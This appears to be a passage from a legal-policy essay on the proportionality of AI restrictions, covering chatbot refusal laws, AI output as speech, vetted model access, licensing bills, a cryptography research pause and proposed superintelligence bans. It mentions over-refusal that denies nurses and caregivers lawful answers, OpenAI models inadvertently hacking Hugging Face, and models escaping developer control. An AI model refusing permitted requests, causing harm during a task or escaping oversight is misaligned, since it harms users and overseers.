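The first condition is much harder for a chatbot to meet. A copyright filter compares an upload with a copy of the protected work. It often fails to recognise parody, but a person looking at the upload could usually decide. Nobody could decide from the text of the question about the heart drug, because the answer is lawful in itself and dangerous only if certain people receive it. If a law made chatbots refuse every such question, no improvement to the filter would enable it to distinguish the nurse from the poisoner.

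A narrower law would have a better chance of passing the proportionality test. Few people have a good reason to ask for step-by-step instructions for making a listed nerve agent, so a filter for those instructions would rarely block a legitimate request. The legislature could list the agents, as copyright holders list their works, and exempt information already in standard medical references. That would also save companies from assessing each request themselves.

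Users must know about a refusal before they can complain. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, some of its safeguards were invisible to users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card on measures that made the model less effective at helping people develop advanced AI. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, Anthropic admitted two days after the launch that it had made the "wrong tradeoff" and began showing users when a safeguard had redirected their request. An invisible safeguard would fail the court's conditions, because a user who receives a poor answer would blame the model or herself.

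Complaints are of limited use even when users can see that the system has refused them. A film-maker whose parody is removed can wait a week for a human to restore it, but the nurse needs her answer before her shift ends. Complaints would mainly help later users, if the company had to correct the classifier whenever reviewers found a pattern of mistakes.

These conditions could soon matter for AI. The EU has a new ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images. General image generators can avoid the ban only if they have adequate safeguards, so in practice it requires them to filter, much as Article 17 does. A court would probably interpret the ban as the EU court interpreted Article 17, and require the filter to let lawful images through.

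### Whose speech a chatbot's answer is

In the United States, a court first has to decide whether a law that restricts AI output restricts anyone's speech. Chatbots have no recognised constitutional rights, but their developers and users do. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and decide what a model should refuse. He compares this to the way social networks select posts, which the Supreme Court treated as expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). He also relies on users' right to receive ideas, whatever the source. The EFF adds that users express themselves through what they ask a chatbot to write.

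The first court to consider whether a chatbot's output is speech left the question open. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after using a chatbot made by Character Technologies, and she sued the company, arguing among other things that the product was dangerously defective. The company replied that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida ruled that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. *The Listener's First Amendment* explains that the claims over the chatbot's design could therefore proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

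*Garcia* does not imply any particular level of scrutiny for laws restricting AI output. Such a law needs only a rational basis if output is not speech, but normally faces strict scrutiny if output is speech and the law targets its content. The free speech group FIRE warned in *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that if output is not protected, the government would have almost limitless power over what AI systems may tell people. The EFF gives the example of a ban on chatbots that criticise the administration.

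That example is a good reason to protect AI output, and the users' right is the firmest basis for that protection. When a screen blocks criticism, readers lose it whether a journalist or a program wrote it. It is less clear that every sentence expresses a choice by the developer, who has never seen most of them.

First Amendment protection for AI output would not make companies immune from liability. Lyons (2026), in *AI Speech is Protected, But Not Immune From Liability*, points out that the law can still punish unprotected speech such as defamation. In July 2026 a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over false statements by its AI (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). Defamation law has its own rules for protecting speech, so a judge can decide such a case without choosing a tier of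 scrutiny for AI output in general.

### Age checks and Minnesota's ban on fake nudes

The level of scrutiny also depends on whether a law blocks information or only makes it harder to reach. Texas requires commercial websites to check that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld this law 6–3. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep such material from children and that the law only incidentally burdens adults' right to see it.

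The choice of tier mattered a great deal because intermediate scrutiny did not require Texas to choose the least restrictive means. The trial judge had used strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because parents could install filters on their children's devices instead. Justice Elena Kagan's dissent called for strict scrutiny because the law impedes adults' access to protected speech on the basis of its content (quoted in Howe, 2025, *Court allows Texas' law on age-verification for pornography sites*).

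*Paxton* would probably support a state law requiring an age check before a chatbot produces sexual material. It gives much less support to a law that makes chatbots refuse adults. It also doesn't easily extend to questions about poisons, because the ruling rests on a category of sexual content that the Constitution protects for adults but not for children.

Lower courts have disagreed about how far states may restrict minors' access to other services. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's limits on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, of the technology site Techdirt, see this as the spread of *Paxton* they had feared. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Nebraska the same month blocked age checks and parental consent rules for social media because they probably violated the rights of users and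 companies. In July the Supreme Court let Texas enforce a law that requires parental permission for most app downloads by minors, as Totenberg and Martin (2026) report in *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*. Lawsuits against the Texas law continue, so the order does not settle which level of scrutiny applies.

A Minnesota case is closer to output screening. A state law that took effect on 1 August 2026 bans companies from letting users make realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not shown in the original photo. xAI, which makes the Grok image generator, sued. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. On 2 October an appeals court suspended it while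 the case continues. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the one-sentence order gave no reasons, so this case has not established what level of scrutiny applies either.

xAI argues that the law is far too broad. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) gives the example of a woman who uploads a picture of herself in a sundress and asks for a bikini instead. The law would forbid this because it has no exception for consent and counts the inner thigh as intimate. In 2020 Minnesota's own supreme court had upheld a law against sharing intimate images under strict scrutiny, largely because that law required intent and lack of consent and exempted uses such as journalism.

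A consent exception would make the ban milder, but an image generator has no way to check whether the person in a photo has agreed. If users only had to tick a box, abusers would tick it. The state could argue that the exception would make the ban less effective, and a court would then have to decide how much protection victims may lose so that other people can edit pictures of themselves. An exemption for medical and artistic images would reduce that protection much less.

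| Rule | Likely scrutiny if AI output is speech |
|---|---|
| Chatbots must refuse adults on a lawful subject | Strict |
| Chatbots must check age before producing sexual material | Intermediate, after *Paxton* |
| Chatbots must not produce fraud or incitement | Rational basis |
| A company decides to refuse | None, because the government has restricted nothing |

### Refusals that no law requires

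Most refusals today belong in the last row. A user can't bring a First Amendment claim against OpenAI for declining to answer, and the conditions in the Polish case bind legislatures, not companies. If Barthold is right, the Constitution protects the company's choice, so a law forcing chatbots to answer would itself need justification. In Europe, the Digital Services Act's duties to give reasons and respect users' rights may help if a chatbot counts as an online intermediary.

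But the law can cause a refusal without ordering one. The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the attacker plan it. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence, which she disputes (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If companies have to pay for harmful answers but not for wrongful refusals, they are encouraged to lower the cut-offs at which their systems refuse, just as fines encourage over-reporting. Article 17 also worked through liability, and the EU court still treated the filtering as an interference by the legislature. American courts have taken a similar view of damages since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the Supreme Court limited defamation awards to protect the press.

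People injured by a harmful answer have rights too, so the risk of wrongful refusals does not rule out all liability. A court could reduce the pressure on companies to refuse too much by holding them liable only if their safeguards were unreasonable, and by considering the rate of wrongful refusals when judging whether those safeguards were reasonable.

### Whether people can look it up elsewhere

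Defenders of screening often argue that a refusal is a light interference because the information exists elsewhere. The nurse can open a drug reference and lose only a few minutes. If so, refusing 10,000 harmless questions wastes perhaps a thousand hours in total, which is a small loss if it prevents even one murder.

But the poisoner can open the same book. The easier an answer is to find elsewhere, the less a refusal hinders the nurse, but the less it reduces the danger. A government cannot consistently claim that the information is widely available when it assesses the interference and that only the chatbot could have supplied it when it assesses the danger. It could still argue that a refusal affects the two people differently, because a nurse has colleagues and a hospital library, while an impulsive poisoner may give up after one refusal. That is plausible for a simple question about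 a dose, and researchers could test part of it by measuring how long volunteers take to find the answer without the chatbot.

The European Court of Human Rights has accepted the argument about alternatives in one case and rejected it in another. In *Akdeniz v. Turkey* (2014), Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish law professor, complained that a court had blocked two music websites. The judges dismissed his complaint, partly because he had many other ways to listen to music. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), he and two other legal scholars challenged the blocking of YouTube and won, because the site carried information they could not easily find elsewhere.

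American courts are less willing to accept the argument when a restriction targets content. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down limits on indecent material online and repeated an older principle that the government may not suppress speech in one place just because people can speak elsewhere.

Chatbots may be moving from the position of the music sites towards that of YouTube. FIRE, writing as an advocate in a brief, already calls AI an "integral and pervasive tool" for finding information. That claim is still easy to rebut in the case of a nurse with a drug reference on her desk. It is more convincing for a man caring for his dying wife at home, who does not know which book to consult or how to apply it to her other medicines. He could find every fact on the web and still lack the explanation, fitted to her case, that the chatbot would have given him.

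The severity of a refusal therefore depends on what else the user can reach, not only on whether the facts are public. One company's refusal is a light interference because the user can look elsewhere. He loses most of his alternatives if a law requires every chatbot to refuse the same question and search engines answer with the same models. A legislature that relies on those alternatives should check regularly whether they still exist, especially for people without professional training.

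## Restricting what AI systems can do and who may use them

A filter blocks a chatbot's answers to particular questions. Developers and governments can also withhold a whole ability, such as breaking into computer networks, from everyone or limit it to people with special permission.

| Restriction, from mild to severe | Whose rights it limits | Whose safety it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access to a dangerous ability | Users who fail the check or can't complete it | People and organisations those users might attack |
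| Delayed release | All users for a time, and the developer's business | Owners of vulnerable systems, who gain time for repairs |
| Licensing before release | The developer's business and perhaps its speech, and users' access | The public, if officials can recognise a dangerous model |
| Limits on publishing research or model weights | Researchers' speech and inquiry, and their readers | Everyone who depends on what the publication would help to attack |
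| A ban on a class of system | Everyone who would build, study or use it | Potentially the whole population |

Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back. The ranking of restrictions is rough, since a licence that takes a week to get limits people less than a two-year delay.

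### Vetted access and delayed release

Anthropic sells one underlying model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

Vetting uses information that a filter lacks. For example, a hospital can confirm that it employs a nurse who asks about lethal doses. But the nurse has to tell the AI company who she is and what she is working on. Vetting can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Because the programmes are for organisations, a student or freelance researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company.

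Whether vetting makes people safer depends on how many attackers and defenders it excludes. Suppose 200 attackers would each use an unrestricted model for five extra break-ins a year, or 1,000 in total. Suppose also that 10,000 organisations would use it to repair their software, each avoiding an average of 0.2 break-ins a year, or 2,000 in total. Finally, suppose a vetting scheme keeps out 90% of the attackers.

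| Defenders who lose access | Break-ins prevented | Break-ins caused by missing repairs | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 200 | 700 fewer |
| 45% | 900 | 900 | None |
| 60% | 900 | 1,200 | 300 more |

A scheme that excludes more than 45% of the defenders is worse than giving the model to everyone. If a freely available model gave both sides half of this advantage, all these figures would halve except the break-even point, which would stay at 45%. Vetting would then achieve less, but users would still have to hand over the same personal information.

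Defenders' access therefore matters for safety as well as for their own rights. In an August letter described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), technology companies argued that AI is already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses. The newspaper also mentions that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the company Hugging Face in July. Checking customers' intentions would probably not have prevented that breach, because nobody intended it.

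Delays have so far been short. Anthropic at first considered its Mythos-class model too disruptive for any existing safeguards and gave it to only a handful of organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public version less than three months later. At the same time, a small group of security specialists and infrastructure providers received the model with some safeguards lifted, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). In September, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but limit the most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

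Delaying a model's public release helps only if the organisations given early access use the time to repair widely used software. Those repairs make even people who have never heard of the model safer. If the organisations repair little, attackers find the same weaknesses when the model is released three months later. A court reviewing a compulsory delay should therefore ask how many serious flaws defenders fixed during it, and whether giving the model to more defenders would have sped up the repairs.

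### What the cyber range results prove

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers can safely stage attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes tests of two OpenAI models on the institute's hardest range. Both models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, although its designers had not planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Until April, no model had completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network.

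On this evidence, European authorities could invoke the precautionary principle, and vetted access would probably pass the suitability step. But the institute had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore show what the safeguards have to prevent, but not how well they work.

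The results also can't show which restriction is necessary. A government that wanted to defend a particular one would need more comparisons.

| Further test on the same range | What a court would learn |
|---|---|
| The public version, with safeguards on | Whether existing safeguards already remove most of the danger |
| The best model that anyone can download | How much ability attackers would keep after the restriction |
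| A network whose defenders use the same model | Whether the model helps attackers more than defenders |

A government would struggle to justify banning the public version if it failed every time. Vetting the users of GPT-6.2 Astra would achieve little if a downloadable model succeeded as often. A typical run with Astra cost only $168, so a court could fairly ask why the government had not made these comparisons. Investigators would still have to estimate the number of attackers from actual crimes.

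A restriction on one company's model also becomes less effective as other models catch up. If a freely available model reaches the same level after six months, a vetting rule that was suitable in January may achieve almost nothing by July. A legislature could make the rule expire unless the regulator shows, with a new comparison, that the restricted model still offers attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

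### Approval before release

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block a dangerous model. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
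| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The government sets binding standards, can block a release and can limit how fast abilities grow |

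The main difference between licensing and a power to block is that a developer who needs a licence, as under the MONITOR Act, has to wait when officials are slow or unsure, while one subject only to a power to block can go ahead. Licensing therefore places the burden of uncertainty on the developer and its users, although the proportionality test normally requires the state to justify an interference.

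At the necessity step, the government would have to explain why a power to block was insufficient. It has a good answer for published weights, because an order issued even a day after publication achieves almost nothing. Its answer is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, since the developer can switch it off, though some harm may occur first. A law could therefore require approval for publishing weights and rely on tests and emergency orders for other models. But such a law would not cover dangers that arise before release, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The SAFE AI Act would address these by requiring tests before a company uses a model internally.

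Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, but calls the government's approach smart and proactive.

A secret regime of this kind would fail in Canada or Europe before a court reached the four questions of the proportionality test, because a limit on a right needs a basis in law that people can read. In the United States, a developer could instead invoke *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. The developer would first have to prove that the government's request carried a threat and that releasing a model is speech.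 Even a developer that dislikes licensing might prefer a statute, because it could then read the criteria and challenge a refusal.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately receive emergency powers to halt a model, while most other measures would take 18 months. Officials would probably have the most intrusive power well before they had settled standards for using it. Hashim and colleagues object to the 18 months because AI is advancing so quickly. A short set of interim criteria would help with both the lack of standards and the delay.

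### The dispute over cryptography research

Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods unpublished. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat and did not affect the official post-quantum encryption standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

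Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two unnamed sources, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government. It also reports that the agency is considering security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

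Such rules would limit researchers' freedom of inquiry most. AI companies employ many foreign experts, who might need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One source told Reuters that the government might classify the findings of some foreign cryptographers, who could then no longer read their own work.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts part of the government's case. She supports careful disclosure when people need time to repair a system, but opposes slowing discovery (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that encryption earns trust by surviving attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, although her argument doesn't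 depend on that.

The joint statement cites Goldwasser's argument with approval. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast the next day that the government had been right to take charge of how this research is done and who sees the results.

The case for a pause depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work. A rival could also make the same discovery independently, and one of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Suppose an American laboratory needs 12 more months to find a practical attack on an old encryption method, and a rival will find it three months after that.

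| Length of pause | American laboratory finds the attack | Rival finds it independently | Warning for defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 12 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| 2 months | Month 14 | Month 15 | 1 month |
| 4 months | Month 16 | Month 15 | None |

The pause doesn't slow the rival, and it uses up the defenders' warning time. But if a spy would copy the finding at once, the rival would have the attack in month 12 without a pause and in month 14 with a two-month pause, or in month 15 if the laboratory used the pause to make theft impossible. The pause is therefore a suitable protection against theft but a poor one against independent discovery. Tighter security at the laboratories would be a milder protection against theft, and Anthropic and OpenAI say they have already tightened it around their most capable models.

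A narrower pause might also be enough. The government has already told everyone to replace the old methods, so defenders may learn little they need from further attacks on them, although the details could help them decide which systems to replace first. Research on the replacements is much more useful, because people can still change them easily. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, without affecting any system in use. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses.

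A pause that covered only attacks on the old methods would preserve most of that benefit. It is unclear whether the NSA asked for something so limited, but Reuters' sources say that Google's cryptography research almost stopped. A court would also want to know exactly what the agency was trying to achieve. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks foreign codes, and learning of a new weakness first would help with both. If a weakness helps the agency spy on others, the agency has a reason to delay fixing it.

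### When code is speech

The US government last tried to control cryptography this strictly in the 1990s, when exporting strong encryption software required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued after officials told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence to publish an encryption program called Snuffle.

In *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), a three-judge appeals court panel ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority held that source code, the form in which programmers write and read software, can express ideas, so the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. American courts allow such a requirement only with strict safeguards, but these rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, did not set a firm deadline for every case and did not provide for court review. The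 appeals court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in 2000 and the larger panel never decided the case, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than people often assume.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000), a ruling by another appeals court, still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. Officials let him export the code in a printed book but required a licence for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes computers do things, the court said the government needs to meet only intermediate scrutiny when it regulates what the code does.

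These cases suggest that different parts of AI research would receive different protection. A paper explaining a weakness in encryption is ordinary speech, and a government that stopped its publication would face a very heavy burden. A working attack program is closer to Junger's code. Weights are harder to classify because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, yet researchers often need them to study how a model works. A court might well apply intermediate scrutiny to a limit on publishing weights, or treat the limit as product regulation. Access to a model on a company's servers looks more like a service, although the right to receive information could still protect users.

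The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union protects scientific research in Article 13 and the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16, so a researcher in the EU doesn't have to prove that code is speech. The Charter allows proportionate limits on both rights.

The EU's Court of Justice gives legislatures more room to restrict business. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), it upheld a rule that made a broadcaster with exclusive football rights let competitors show short news extracts for almost nothing, because business freedom must be considered in relation to its role in society. In *Commission v Hungary* (2020), the court was stricter about a law that had prevented the Central European University from continuing its American degree programmes in Budapest. It found that the law violated both academic and business freedom, partly because Hungary had not shown that the university posed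 any real danger.

A company that has to wait for approval to sell its model would mainly rely on Article 16, and would probably lose if the danger was serious and the procedure was fair. A university group that could not publish its findings would have a much better case. The AI Act already reflects this difference by exempting systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

### Bans and the fear of catastrophe

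The most severe proposals would ban anyone from building certain kinds of AI system. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The SAFE AI Act is milder, but Hashim and colleagues point out that its limits on the pace of development could in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research.

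Many supporters of such bans fear that AI could kill everyone or permanently escape human control. Dangers of this size distort balancing. About eight billion people are alive, so a measure that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion saves eight lives in expectation, as many as the hypothetical scanner. Lowering it by one in a million would save 8,000, and counting future generations would make the numbers far larger. Nobody could measure a change as small as one in a billion, but an official could use this reasoning to defend reading every AI researcher's email. Threshold deontologists, who let a right give way when enough is at stake, have the same problem, because an unlimited danger exceeds any threshold.

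But the restriction might also raise the risk by one in a billion, for example by moving research from universities to secret military laboratories. The same multiplication would then count equally against it. So the size of a catastrophe supports a restriction only if the government has evidence that the restriction is more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it.

American courts have already tried weighing how grave a danger is against how unlikely it is. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. It asked whether the gravity of the danger, discounted by its improbability, justified the limit on speech, and the danger of an overthrow was so grave that its improbability hardly mattered. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court adopted a firmer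 rule, which protects advocacy of lawbreaking unless the speaker means to provoke imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, while wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. Within months, others published similar information, and the government dropped the case. The judge was right that only the second mistake was irreversible, but the order could protect the public only by keeping the information secret, which it failed to do.

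Irreversibility is also the best argument for fixed prohibitions. Courts that balance case by case can correct a mistake in the next case, but they may not get that chance after a large enough catastrophe. A fixed rule is harder to weaken through a series of individually reasonable exceptions. It also applies to every competitor, so no company has to give up an advantage alone. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits germ weapons whatever military benefit a state expects from them.

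Even that treaty has to distinguish between purposes, because it allows germs and toxins in types and quantities justified by peaceful work such as vaccine research. The boundary is harder to draw for a ban on superintelligence, because no agreed test identifies a superintelligent system. The American bill therefore relies on precursor traits, and the magazine *Reason* argued in November that it would make some of today's AI illegal. If a ban is too broad, people may also die of diseases that the forbidden systems would have helped to cure. A legislature that weighs each measure separately can restrict the dangerous ability and still allow the useful ones.

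Irreversibility often justifies a delay better than a permanent ban. Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring 20 units of benefit a year for three years, but there is a 5% chance that the weights would help people build a weapon that causes 1,000 units of harm. A year of testing would reveal whether the weights would help them build it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
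| Never publish | No benefit and no harm | 0 |
| Publish now | 3 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 10 |
| Test for a year and publish only if safe | 0.95 × 2 × 20 | 38 |

Publishing now is better than a permanent ban, but waiting is better than both. Economists call the advantage of waiting for information "option value". Users would lose even less if the developer let them use the model on the developer's servers during the year, and the developer could end that access if the tests went badly. Waiting is worthwhile here only because the tests are informative. If the year produced no new evidence, publishing afterward would be worth 2 × 20 − 50 = −10. A government that imposes a delay should therefore have to explain what it expects to learn.

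This calculation still treats the harm as a known, finite number. If supporters of a ban say the harm is unlimited, even a tiny remaining chance of a testing error would rule out publication forever. Refining the scales in Alexy's formula doesn't solve the problem, because the choice of scale can decide the result.

A legislature can take such a danger seriously without letting it justify every measure. In its ruling on police data analysis, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the importance of an aim and the evidence of danger as separate conditions. A similar rule for AI would require evidence that a particular AI ability could lead to the catastrophe and that the restriction would make this less likely. The government would also have to compare the restriction with the next milder one. If licensing already removed nine-tenths of the danger, only the remaining tenth could justify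 a ban. Some measures would be unlawful whatever the forecast, such as torturing an engineer to find a stolen model.

A ban on publishing a model's weights would have a good chance of passing the proportionality test if tests had shown that the model could guide untrained people through making a deadly pathogen, and if no comparable model was already available. A ban on everything that might lead to superintelligence would need evidence about which traits of AI systems lead to it, and about whether other countries would stop too.
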